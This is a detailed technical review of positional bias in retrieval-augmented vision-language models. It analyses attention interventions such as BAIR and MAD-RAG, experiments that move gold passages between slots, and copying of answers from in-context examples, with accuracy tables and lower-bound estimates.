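Their other results suggest that in at least some tests, such coincidences don't account for most successes, unless retrieval made readers depend on text they did not need. On satellite images, 79% of SkySenseGPT's correct answers with retrieval were also correct without it, as were 95% of EarthDial's. If a reader can answer from the image alone, its success is a positional coincidence only if moving the correct paragraph lets another paragraph mislead it. Retrieved text can mislead a reader in this way, since a quarter of the answers SkySenseGPT got right without retrieval became wrong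 with it. But Jung and Wang don't report how many answers become wrong this way when the paragraph moves.

### BAIR: changing the attention

Jung and Wang also change the readers' attention directly with a method called BAIR (Bottleneck Attention Intervention for Recovery). If attention to the end of the text causes copying, weakening that attention should change the answers. BAIR requires no training. One part restores attention to the image, and another penalizes text near the edges of the prompt.

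For the visual part, BAIR first runs the reader with the image and question but no retrieved text, and records the mass and sharpness of its visual attention. It then runs the full prompt and adjusts the last token's raw attention scores, the numbers that the network converts into weights. It sharpens the scores of the image tokens until they match the recorded sharpness. Next, it adds the same constant *c* to each of them to restore the recorded mass *M*\*:

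*c* = log[*M*\*/(1 − *M*\*)] + log *T* − log *V*

Here *T* is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the text tokens, and *V* is the same sum for the sharpened image tokens. If the image originally received half the attention and *T* is now four times *V*, then *c* is log 4, or about 1.39. The setting α determines how far BAIR moves the scores towards this target. In the chest X-ray test, α = 0.5, which moves them halfway, gave the best accuracy.

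For the positional part, BAIR compares the average score of the first 20% of the text tokens, and of the last 20%, with the average of all the text tokens. Call the excess at the beginning λ₁ and the excess at the end λ₂, setting either to zero if there is no excess. In a text of *L* tokens, the score of token *j* falls by

λ₁ × max(0, 1 − 2*j*/*L*)² + λ₂ × max(0, 2*j*/*L* − 1)²

The penalty is zero in the middle of the text and grows towards either end. Suppose the text has 1,000 tokens and λ₂ is 2, with no excess at the beginning. The last token's score falls by 2, which divides its weight by about 7.4 before the network rescales all the weights. Token 750's score falls by 0.5, which divides its weight by about 1.6. Scores in the first half of the text don't change.

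The table compares ordinary retrieval with retrieval plus BAIR. For the chest X-rays, the correction and degradation rates are average gains and losses in F1, not shares of answers.

| Reader and test | Accuracy | Correction rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, chest X-rays | 66.33% → 68.31% | 28.00% → 24.25% | 13.56% → 8.40% |
| CheXagent-8B, chest X-rays | 64.56% → 66.17% | 15.88% → 12.38% | 10.36% → 6.04% |
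| Qwen2.5-VL, FACET | 84.34% → 88.56% | 26.62% → 50.31% | 5.41% → 4.64% |
| DeepSeek-VL, FACET | 90.89% → 91.02% | 31.05% → 30.95% | 2.64% → 2.48% |
| SkySenseGPT, satellite images | 65.74% → 66.31% | 44.68% → 44.02% | 24.75% → 23.63% |
| EarthDial, satellite images | 91.28% → 91.72% | 60.82% → 59.70% | 6.47% → 5.92% |

On chest X-rays, BAIR reduced both the good and the bad effects of retrieval, but it reduced the bad effects more. MedGemma's correction rate fell by about 13% of its original value and its degradation rate by 38%. For CheXagent, the falls were 22% and 42%. Ignoring the text in a random share of cases would also lower both rates, but in the same proportion. BAIR therefore did better than ignoring the text indiscriminately, which is fairly good evidence that attention affects these readers' answers.

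The largest gain in accuracy, for Qwen2.5-VL on FACET, is weak evidence about the effect of position because the text has no pronoun to copy. Accuracy probably rose because the model relied more on the photograph. The gains on satellite images are no larger than the standard deviations Jung and Wang report for those accuracies, although comparing the same images with and without BAIR could still detect a small effect.

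### Separating the visual and positional parts

An ablation on MedGemma with the chest X-rays is more informative about position. Jung and Wang ran each part of BAIR alone and show the results in a chart without exact figures. With only the positional penalty, the correction and degradation rates both stayed relatively high. Degradation fell further with only the visual part, but correction was also lower. The visual part therefore seems responsible for most of the fall in degradation, which is BAIR's clearest benefit on these images.

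Comparing BAIR with MAD-RAG, which Zhao and colleagues propose in *When RAG Hurts*, also suggests that most of the gain does not require a positional penalty. MAD-RAG strengthens attention to the image and has no such penalty. In Jung and Wang's tests on the chest X-rays, MedGemma reached 68.03% with MAD-RAG and 68.31% with BAIR, each with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. BAIR's lead was larger with CheXagent, at 66.17% against 64.79%.

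Jung and Wang also tested MS-PoE, which changes how a model represents token positions and does nothing specific to the image. It raised MedGemma's accuracy to 67.17% and CheXagent's to 66.45%, slightly above BAIR's result for CheXagent. These gains are some of the paper's better evidence that position affects these readers. But MS-PoE also raised DeepSeek-VL's accuracy on FACET from 90.89% to 91.82%, where the text has no answer to copy, so a method that alters position can help a reader without removing any positional coincidences.

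The layout of the chest X-ray prompts makes the positional penalty even harder to interpret. If the five reports are equally long and fill the text, the true report runs from 40% to 60% of the way through. Its tokens lose at most 4% of λ₁ or λ₂, while those in the last report lose between 36% and 100% of λ₂. Whenever the penalty is active, it favours the patient's own report over the distractors at the edges. It could therefore raise accuracy in this layout and lower it if the true report were first or last.

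The penalty also covers all the text in the prompt, including the instruction and the question, so the tokens at the edges may not belong to a retrieved report. BAIR intervenes only while the reader processes the prompt, just before the first word of its answer. From the second word onwards, the reader attends to the retrieved reports as usual. An X-ray description is many words long, so BAIR can't directly prevent a reader from copying later in the answer.

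An experiment that changes a model's attention needs a control that changes it arbitrarily by the same amount. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), a study of how models reason about images, describes such an experiment. It kept the total attention to the image constant and redistributed it according to either a pattern taken from the model's own reasoning or an equally concentrated random pattern. Changing the pattern affected the answers, although even the ideal pattern recovered only 49% to 60% of the examples under study. For BAIR's penalty, the corresponding control would be an equally strong penalty on the middle of the text or on random tokens, which Jung and Wang do not include.

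### MAD-RAG and attention in the opposite direction

Zhao and colleagues developed MAD-RAG for the same problem, in which correct answers become wrong when accurate text is added. They observe that the usual prompt puts the image first, then the question, then the retrieved text, so causal masking prevents the question tokens from attending to the text. MAD-RAG repeats the question after the text and mixes the attention outputs of the two copies, normally in equal parts, so that the second copy keeps some of the first one's focus on the image.

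On OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, repeating the question and mixing attention raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 65.46% to 70.22%. Repetition alone raised it to 69.65%, so most of the gain came from the prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repetition added only 0.05 points and the mixing added another 1.06.

MAD-RAG also raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on InfoSeek, from 43.31% to 50.19%, when the model was given a single retrieved passage that was likely to contain the answer. A reader with one passage can't choose the wrong slot, so text can interfere with the use of an image even when position isn't a factor. This supports the claim about visual distraction, but it is not evidence that the successes were positional coincidences.

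ALFAR, an earlier method that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison, is based on the opposite diagnosis, that readers pay too much attention to the image. It therefore shifts attention towards the retrieved text. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, accuracy rose from 45.71% to 48.09% with ALFAR and to 48.43% with MAD-RAG. On the same questions, ALFAR lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 44.01% to 38.70%. When methods with opposite aims both help the same reader, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence for either diagnosis.

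### An experiment on section order

The chest X-ray data would allow a fairly simple test of whether readers copy from the end or look for the Impression. The experimenter would put the Impression before the Findings in every report in the prompt and leave the reports' slots, the questions and the X-rays unchanged. Each section makes sense by itself, so swapping them should damage the text less than moving single sentences. The experimenter should also ask about details that appear only in the Findings, so that the Impression is not always the relevant section.

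| Last section | Question asks about | Reader that copies from the end uses | Reader that follows the question uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | Primary impressions | Impression | Impression |
| Findings | Primary impressions | Findings | Impression |
| Impression | A detail in the Findings | Impression | Findings |
| Findings | A detail in the Findings | Findings | Findings |

If Jung and Wang's reports kept the usual order, their results correspond to the first row, where the two readers behave alike. The two readers differ in the second and third rows. A test could start with the answers that are correct when the relevant section comes last and move that section to the front. The share that become wrong would directly estimate how many successes depend on the section's location. Repeating the unchanged prompts would show how many answers change for unrelated reasons.

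To test whether attention to the end of the text causes the copying, the experimenter could rerun both section orders with only BAIR's positional penalty, which applies to the edges of the text, and then with an equally strong penalty on the middle. If attention to the end is the cause, the edge penalty should reduce the number of answers that change with section order, and the middle penalty should not. The experimenter should also place the true report in each of the five slots in turn, because the edge penalty automatically favours it in the third.

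## What moving the correct passage shows about copying

Jung and Wang compared patients whose evidence happened to lie in different places. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues ask the same question several times, moving the gold passage each time. This tests the broader claim that a reader can answer correctly because of where the evidence lies. Their results can't confirm that readers copy from the end of a medical report, because they vary only where a whole passage appears.

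### Three prompts for each question

Each question gets three prompts with the same image, instruction and ten passages. The gold passage is in slot 0 in one prompt, slot 4 in another and slot 9 in the third. The nine distractors keep their order.

The distractors come from the retriever's top 50 results, minus every passage labelled as gold, so they are as difficult as those a real system would show its reader.

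The researchers drew 500 random questions from each of InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, then dropped four InfoSeek questions that lacked enough distractors. They tested three open readers: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, and InternVL3-8B, from a different model family. Before most of the experiments, they recorded what result would count as an effect, so they had less freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the main comparison with 2,000 questions.

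The gold labels are less reliable than the rest of the design because software chose them. The versions of the two benchmarks used here come from M2KR, a collection that Lin, Mei and colleagues (2024) assembled in *PreFLMR* to train and test retrievers. They removed InfoSeek questions whose answers did not appear in the linked Wikipedia document. Without this filter, many questions would have no true gold passage. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, estimate that the linked page fails to support about 22% of the original InfoSeek answers, compared with 1% for Encyclopedic-VQA. Even after filtering, a passage may contain the right number or name in a sentence about something else.

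Bad labels probably make the effect of position look smaller. If a passage labelled gold doesn't support the answer, moving it should rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. If an unlabelled distractor also contains the answer, which Lin and colleagues say is common in such collections, the reader can still find the answer there after the gold passage moves.

For 142 of the 496 InfoSeek questions, the top 50 results contained no gold passage, so the researchers inserted one from the dataset's list. Excluding such questions from both benchmarks changed the difference between the first and last slots by less than two points for every reader.

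### Accuracy in three slots

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 224 of the 496 InfoSeek questions correctly when the gold passage was in slot 0, 160 when it was in slot 4, and 142 when it was in slot 9. The table gives the percentages for all six combinations of reader and benchmark.

| Reader and benchmark | Gold in slot 0 | Gold in slot 4 | Gold in slot 9 | Drop from slot 0 to slot 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
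| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InfoSeek | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 16.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 63.2% | 38.6% | 36.8% | 26.4 points |
| InternVL3-8B, InfoSeek | 40.1% | 23.8% | 22.2% | 17.9 points |
| InternVL3-8B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 59.1% | 36.5% | 35.9% | 23.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, InfoSeek | 51.6% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 65.6% | 44.4% | 47.4% | 18.2 points |

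Every drop from slot 0 to slot 9 is far too large to be due to chance. Most of each drop occurs by slot 4, and the differences between slots 4 and 9 are small and vary in direction.

The size of the drop depends partly on the scoring rule. InfoSeek's strict rule marks some wordy but correct answers wrong, more often when the gold passage comes first. If any answer containing the reference counts as correct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop on InfoSeek grows from 16.5 points to about 23. On Encyclopedic-VQA, requiring an exact match reduces the model's drop from 26.4 points to 17.8.

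All of these rules compare strings, so they can miss a correct paraphrase. In *BERAG*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment using BEM, which compares meanings. They took 256 Encyclopedic-VQA questions with 20 retrieved passages each and moved the gold passage between blocks of four slots. Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL lost more than ten points when the gold passage was outside the first four slots. Each move swapped the gold passage with a distractor, so the order of the distractors changed slightly, but the result makes it unlikely that string matching created the effect.

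### The minimum share of coincidences

When the gold passage moved from slot 0 to slot 9, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers on InfoSeek fell from 224 to 142, so at least 82 of the original 224 (37%) became wrong. By the counterfactual definition, these answers are positional coincidences relative to slot 9.

This is Tian and Pearl's lower bound, (*a* − *b*)/*a*, with *a* = 45.2% and *b* = 28.6%. Their upper bound here is 100%, because in principle all 224 correct answers could have become wrong while 142 others became right.

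Dividing the confidence interval for each drop by the accuracy in slot 0 gives an interval for the minimum share. The interval is slightly rough because this calculation treats the accuracy in slot 0 as exact. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, the table uses an assumed margin of four points either side of the 16.5-point drop, about the same as for the other two readers on the same questions.

| Reader and benchmark | Minimum share of slot 0 successes that fail in slot 9 | Approximate 95% interval |
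|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InfoSeek | 37% | 28% to 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 42% | 35% to 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, InfoSeek | 45% | 35% to 55% |
| InternVL3-8B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 39% | 32% to 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, InfoSeek | 31% | 24% to 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 28% | 22% to 34% |

The true shares are higher if any answers went from wrong to right, since each such gain hides a loss. The width of a paired interval depends on how many answers changed, so it can be used to estimate the losses and gains separately. With *b* losses, *c* gains, *n* questions and a standard error *SE*,

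*b* + *c* ≈ (*n* × *SE*)² + (*b* − *c*)²/*n*

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Encyclopedic-VQA, the interval implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, so about 150 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. Since the net loss was 132, roughly 141 answers went from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. The reader answered 316 questions correctly with the gold passage in slot 0, and it got about 45% of those wrong with the passage in slot 9. The minimum share, based on the net loss alone, is 42%. For the four combinations with the other two readers, the same calculation gives shares four to seven points above the minimum. The minimum is therefore fairly close to the true share for this pair of slots.

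The 37% minimum share still leaves out answers that are correct with the passage in slot 9 but wrong with it in some other slot. It also depends on the choice of questions. For the 254 InfoSeek questions where the retriever itself had put a gold passage in the top ten, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.8% with that passage first and 42.1% with it last. The minimum share for these questions is only 17%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 28%, so the 37% may overstate the minimum for ordinary retrieval.

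### Answers the reader already knew

Another reason for caution is that some correct answers come from parametric knowledge, and Jieyuan Liu and colleagues did not measure how many. *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 23.7% on InfoSeek without retrieval, although another table in the paper gives the same figure for a simple retrieval system. *ReAG* (2025) puts the score without retrieval at around 20%. Both papers used different selections of InfoSeek questions from Liu and colleagues, so these figures are only a rough guide.

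The reader's accuracy is 28.6% when the gold passage is in slot 9, so the passage may add little there to what the reader already knows. If memory alone accounts for 20 of the 45.2 points in slot 0, and all of those answers stay correct when the passage moves, the remaining 25 points come from questions for which the reader needs the passage. A drop of 16.5 points would then mean that about two thirds of these successes depended on the gold passage being first.

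Some memorized answers may not survive the move, because a distractor in slot 0 can mislead the reader. Such an answer is still a positional coincidence, but the gold passage helped only by keeping a misleading passage out of first place.

### Passages in front of the gold passage

Neither the 37% nor the higher estimates show that the reader copied blindly. It might have matched the gold passage to the photograph when that passage came first, but missed it when it came after nine plausible alternatives. Varying the length of the list gives some idea of which explanation is more likely. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek with lists of 3 to 20 passages.

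| Slot of the gold passage | 3 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| 1 | 40.3% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 41.1% | 37.3% | – | – |
| 4 | – | 34.7% | 32.3% | – |
| 9 | – | – | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| 19 | – | – | – | 26.0% |

Distractors lower accuracy much more when they come before the gold passage than when they come after it. With the gold passage in slot 9, adding ten more distractors after it lowers accuracy only from 28.6% to 26.6%. But a single distractor ahead of it in a list of three lowers accuracy by 7.7 points on InfoSeek and 11.2 points on Encyclopedic-VQA.

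The reader's accuracy falls from about 40% when the correct passage is in slot 1 or 2 to about 26% when it is in slot 19. If the reader only copied from slot 0, accuracy would be about the same in all of these slots. So the reader often uses passages other than the first, but is less likely to use the correct one when more distractors come before it. This looks more like a strong bias toward early passages than a fixed rule of copying the first one.

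The minimum share of coincidences also grows with the length of the list. A comparison of the first slot with the last gives a minimum of 14% for three passages, 26% for five, 37% for ten and 40% for twenty. A share of coincidences therefore describes a reader at a particular list length. The experiments stop at twenty passages, so extending the trend to much longer contexts would be unsafe.

Position also doesn't explain many of the errors. When the gold passage was the only passage in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 54.4% of the InfoSeek questions correctly. Some of the failures may reflect strict scoring or bad gold labels, but in others the passage presumably contained the answer and the model missed it.

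### Where the wrong answers come from

The wrong answers are better evidence of copying than the drop in accuracy, because they can often be traced to a passage. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues search the ten passages for each wrong answer and sort the errors into four categories:

- **Extraction failed**: the answer appears only in the gold passage. For Dominus Flevit, the reader might name another person mentioned in the right article.
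- **Distractor lift**: the answer appears in at least one distractor but not in the gold passage, like the architect of a different church.
- **Ambiguous**: the answer appears in both the gold passage and a distractor.
- **Hallucinated**: the answer appears in none of the passages.

The table shows how the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek are distributed among these categories.

| | Gold in slot 0 | Gold in slot 4 | Gold in slot 9 |
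|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 272 | 336 | 354 |
| Extraction failed | 36.4% | 17.9% | 13.8% |
| Distractor lift | 30.1% | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| Ambiguous or hallucinated | 33.5% | 28.8% | 29.7% |

As the gold passage moves from first to last, the number of answers copied from distractors rises from about 82 to 200. This increase of 118 exceeds the net increase of 82 in all errors because failed extractions fall from about 99 to 49. The reader's errors shift from taking the wrong phrase from the gold passage toward taking a phrase from a distractor.

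Both changes are expected if the reader favours early passages. When the gold passage is in slot 0, such a reader takes its phrase from the right article even if it doesn't check relevance, and any mistake counts as a failed extraction. When a distractor is in slot 0, the same bias produces a distractor lift.

The categories are based on string matching, so individual errors can be misclassified. A short answer such as "France" might appear in a distractor by coincidence, even though the reader produced it from memory. A paraphrase of a distractor might match nothing and count as a hallucination. These mistakes don't easily explain the trend, because all three prompts have the same ten passages to match against. A stricter text normalization rule moved none of these 962 errors to another category.

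### Changing the order of the distractors

The Dresden station example shows why the source of an error can still be ambiguous. The wrong answer came from a passage about Munich that was in slot 0 but was also the distractor the retriever ranked highest. The reader may have used it because it came first, or because an article about public transport in another German city resembled the question more than the other distractors did.

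To separate these explanations, Jieyuan Liu and colleagues kept the gold passage in slot 9 and varied the order of the nine distractors before it. They used the retriever's order in one prompt, the reverse order in another, and a random order for each question in a third. In the reversed prompt, the best-ranked distractor is in slot 8 and the lowest-ranked is in slot 0.

The table covers only the wrong answers copied from distractors. A reader that picked one of the nine distractors at random would choose any given slot, or any given distractor, 11.1% of the time.

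| Benchmark and distractor order | Lifted answers | Share from slot 0 | Share from the best-ranked distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, retriever's order | 199 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| InfoSeek, reversed | 190 | 38.4% | 3.7% |
| InfoSeek, random | 208 | 46.6% | 18.8% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, retriever's order | 213 | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, reversed | 217 | 52.1% | 5.5% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, random | 197 | 46.2% | 16.8% |

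With the InfoSeek distractors in reverse order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 73 wrong answers from the lowest-ranked distractor, in slot 0, and only 7 from the highest-ranked one, in slot 8. Relevance alone can't explain this, and it is the paper's clearest evidence for a positional heuristic, because the wrong answers still come from slot 0 after the passage there has changed.

Jieyuan Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the reader follows slot, not similarity. They average the reversed and random orders, where the best-ranked distractor supplied 11.2% of lifted answers on InfoSeek, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. But this average combines two different results. In the reversed order, the best-ranked distractor was always in slot 8, which the reader rarely uses, and the rate was far below chance. In the random order, it supplied 39 of 208 lifted answers, compared with about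 23 expected if content had no effect. On Encyclopedic-VQA, it supplied 33 of 197, compared with about 22 expected.

Content therefore seems to matter too, though much less than position. The share of answers taken from slot 0 on InfoSeek also suggests this, since it was 55.8% with the best-ranked distractor there and 38.4% with the lowest-ranked. Even the lowest-ranked of these nine distractors was a close match for a knowledge base of 98,000 passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reader would copy from a first passage that was obviously irrelevant.

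The count may credit the wrong slot, because the same wrong answer can appear in several distractors and string matching can't show which one the reader used. If the matching rule credited the earliest of them, it would inflate the figures for slot 0. That alone probably wouldn't explain a ratio of 73 to 7, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Rearranging the distractors changed the wrong answers much more than it changed accuracy. On InfoSeek, accuracy was 28.8% with the distractors in the retriever's order, 31.3% when that order was reversed and 28.0% when it was random. Chance could explain both differences from the retriever's order.

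The shuffle concerns wrong answers, so it doesn't directly measure positional coincidences, which are right answers. But a reader that takes an answer from slot 0 when the passage there is wrong probably does so sometimes when the passage is right. In the retriever's order, with the gold passage last, the reader took about 111 wrong answers from the distractor in slot 0. At least 82 of its errors in that arrangement were on questions it had answered correctly with the gold passage first. The published totals don't show how many questions belong to both groups. Counting them would give a much more direct estimate of how many successes came from copying by position, and the researchers' released predictions should make that possible.

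### A second gold passage in slot 0

If the reader favours slot 0, putting the answer there should raise accuracy even when another passage already supplies it. The earlier results on the 240 InfoSeek questions with at least two gold passages support this. When slot 9 held a gold passage, adding another in slot 0 raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 19.2 points, while adding it in slot 4 raised accuracy by 7.1 points. Repetition can therefore explain only part of the gain from slot 0. When slot 0 already held a gold passage, adding another in slot 4 raised accuracy by 0.4 points (interval −2.9 to 4.2).

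The researchers checked that both passages contained the answer string in all 240 cases. The passages were otherwise fairly different, with a typical pair sharing only about 16% of their combined distinct words. The results were similar for the 228 questions with text or date answers, for which string matching is most reliable. But a passage can contain the answer string without explaining it clearly, and the retriever had ranked the second gold passage lower than the first. A late second passage may have added little partly because it was weaker evidence.

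### A larger reader

The readers discussed so far have seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger model might search a list of passages more thoroughly. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On the same InfoSeek questions, its accuracy fell by 10.5 points between the first and last slots, compared with 16.5 for the 7B version. With the more lenient scoring rule, the drops were about 15 and 23 points. The larger model's drop was about a third smaller under either rule.

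The 32B model's drop of 10.5 points is still substantial, but it probably represents a smaller share of its correct answers. If the 32B model is at least as accurate as the 7B model with the gold passage in slot 0, the minimum share of those correct answers that it loses when the passage moves to slot 9 is at most 23%, compared with 37% for the 7B model.

Comparing two sizes of one model family cannot establish how the effect changes with scale, because the models may also differ in their training. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that size is not the only factor. It has about as many parameters as InternVL3-8B, but its minimum share of coincidences on InfoSeek was 31%, compared with 45% for InternVL3-8B. All of these are open models, and none is close to the strongest current systems, so the 37% should not be applied to those systems without running the same test on them.

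## Copying the answer of a retrieved example

Some systems retrieve solved examples instead of passages. Each example has an image, a question and the correct answer, and the system puts several of them in the prompt before the new image and question. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the prompt without further training.

The retriever chooses examples whose images and questions resemble the new ones, and similar questions often have the same answer. If a photograph shows a surfer and the question is "What sport is this?", the closest examples will probably show other surfers and have the answer "surfing". A model given these examples can then be right without using the new photograph.

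Position matters because systems often sort the examples by increasing similarity, which puts the closest one last, just before the new question. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025), a study of image captioning, uses this order because models tend to give the last examples more weight. The order also lets a model score well by copying the last answer. As with copying from passages, a correct answer copied this way is a positional coincidence if the model would get it wrong with the same example in another position.

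### Which example the model repeats

Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this copying in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* Their main model was IDEFICS, an open vision-language model with nine billion parameters that is now several generations old. They compared each output with the answer of every example in the prompt and counted only identical answers as matches. They excluded yes/no answers, which match too easily by chance.

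With randomly chosen examples, exact matches were extremely rare. With examples chosen for similarity, the output matched the last example's answer in 12% of visual question-answering cases, however many examples the prompt contained. For captions, the share fell from 24% with four examples to 4% with 32. When the researchers reversed the order, so that the most similar example came first, the model repeated the last answer less often, but still more often than the earlier answers. They concluded that the model favours the last example over the most similar one.

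The counting rule exaggerates this preference. Similar examples often share an answer, and when several matched the model's answer, the researchers recorded only the last. A match also doesn't prove copying, because a model that reads the image correctly will match any example with the right answer. But the rule counts every match with the last example, so 12% is an upper limit on how often IDEFICS copied that example's answer word for word.

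A second analysis supports the conclusion for captions but not for questions. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues estimated how strongly the score depended on the similarity between each example's answer and the correct one. For captions with four examples, the last example had the largest coefficient whether it was the most or the least similar. For questions, the last example had the largest coefficient (0.20) when it was the most similar, but the smallest (0.06) when it was the least similar.

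### How much the order contributes

The accuracy figures show more directly what copying could achieve. The table gives results for IDEFICS with 16 examples. The task in ImageNet is to assign an image to one of 1,000 object classes. In SST-2 it is to classify a sentence, shown as an image, as positive or negative, and in Hateful Memes it is to decide whether a meme is hateful. OK-VQA and VQAv2 contain open questions about images. The last column gives the accuracy of a similarity-weighted vote among the retrieved answers, which does not use IDEFICS.

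| Task | Random examples | Similar examples, closest last | Similar examples, closest first | Vote without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9% | 75.2% | 71.8% | 79.5% |
| SST-2 | 57.6% | 82.8% | 67.7% | 83.0% |
| Hateful Memes | 52.0% | 63.4% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| OK-VQA | 42.6% | 46.9% | 46.2% | 15.1% |
| VQAv2 | 55.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 43.1% |

On SST-2, similar examples raised accuracy by 25.2 points over random ones, but only 10.1 of those points (40%) remained when the closest example came first instead of last. Both prompts contained the same examples, so the other 60% of the gain depended on their order. On ImageNet, 93% of the gain remained after the same reversal, so a preference for the last example explains little of it. However, a vote among the retrieved labels was more accurate than IDEFICS, so the model may have repeated the label that most of the examples shared.

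Voting and copying explain much less of the accuracy on the open questions. IDEFICS answered 42.6% of the OK-VQA questions correctly with random examples, which rarely contain the right answer, and similar examples added only 4.3 points.

Bertini Baldassini and colleagues also replaced the images in the similar examples with random ones, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 71.8%. When they kept the images but attached random answers, it fell to 0.2%, and OK-VQA accuracy fell from 46.9% to 3.1%. The model was therefore relying heavily on the examples' text and hardly at all on their images. For captions, dos Santos and colleagues similarly found that blacking out the example images made little difference to most of their seven models.

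### When the last medical example has the right answer

*SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of example order on medical questions. Eleven medical experts wrote 111 problems, each with a question about an image and 2 to 19 solved examples. The experts picked the examples by hand rather than with a retriever, but the prompts have the same form as retrieval-augmented ones. In 69 problems, at least one example had the same answer as the question.

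The researchers rearranged the examples in these 69 problems and ran nine models on them. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. Accuracy was up to 71 percentage points higher when the matching answer was in the last example than when it was in an earlier one, and up to 47 points lower when it was in the first example than when it was in a later one.

A model that copies late examples would be expected to lose accuracy when the match comes first, so the 47-point loss is not separate evidence that models avoid the first example. Suppose a problem has three examples, only one of which matches, and the model always copies the last answer. It is right when the match is last and wrong otherwise, a difference of 100 points. If a match that isn't first is equally often second or third, the model is right in half of those cases and never when the match is first, so putting the match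 first lowers accuracy by 50 points. With *n* examples, the drop is 100/(*n* − 1) points. With only two examples, the first-position and last-position comparisons are identical, because a match that isn't first must be last.

Both figures are the largest changes among nine models and may come from two different models, so the typical effect is smaller. Rieff and colleagues do not name the model or models in their text. The nine are probably the open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, that they also tested with irrelevant examples. That group does not include GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

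A larger version of the benchmark averages over many orders of the examples. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model on it, scored 34.8% without examples and 53.8% with them. Because of the averaging, a fixed order can't explain this 19-point gain, but copying still might. Picking a random example's answer scores 25.4%, and always copying the last example's answer would score about the same when averaged over the orders. If the model kept its correct answers and copied the last example's answer for the other questions, it would score about 51% (34.8 + 0.652 × 25.4). This assumes that examples with the correct answer are equally common for questions the model can and can't answer without examples.

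### Examples from a different dataset

Taking examples from another dataset makes them less likely to share the new question's answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, did this with OK-VQA and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the question's own dataset but usually rose little or not at all with more examples from the other one. The paper also shows cases where a model copied an example's answer and was wrong, but it does not count how often this happened.

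Their results for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, let us separate the effect of similarity from that of the change of dataset. Without examples, the model answered 54.1% of OK-VQA questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy with 32.

| Source of the examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| TextVQA | 52.8% | 48.6% |

Similar OK-VQA examples raised accuracy by 5 points over using no examples, but similar TextVQA examples lowered it by 5.5 points. A different answer format or subject could also lower accuracy, but those differences affect random examples too, and changing the dataset lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points with random examples, compared with 10.6 with similar ones. The larger drop is consistent with copying, because a model that copies would be more likely to copy from a similar example, whether or not its answer is right.

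Other results in the same paper suggest the opposite. On TextVQA questions, IDEFICS2 scored 65.9% with 16 similar examples from TextVQA and 69.0% with 16 from OK-VQA. This may be because similar photographs rarely contain the same words, so copying from TextVQA examples works poorly even for TextVQA questions. On two reasoning datasets, where a language model judged the answers and format mattered less, Huang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for examples from the question's own dataset.

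### Balancing the answers

A simple majority vote fails if every possible answer appears equally often among the examples. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues tested this balanced case on SST-2 and Hateful Memes, which have two labels each. They took the same number of closest examples for each label and again sorted them by increasing similarity.

According to their text, similar examples raised accuracy by 18.9 points over random ones, and 8.4 of those points (44%) remained after balancing. Averaging the results in their table instead gives 10.0 of 16.9 points, or 59%. The share varied widely. On SST-2, 26% of the gain remained with four examples and all of it with 32.

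The gain that remained after balancing could come from copying rather than learning. The closest example still came last, so a model could copy its answer and often be right. Voting may not explain all of the lost gain either, because balancing also replaced some close examples with less similar ones.

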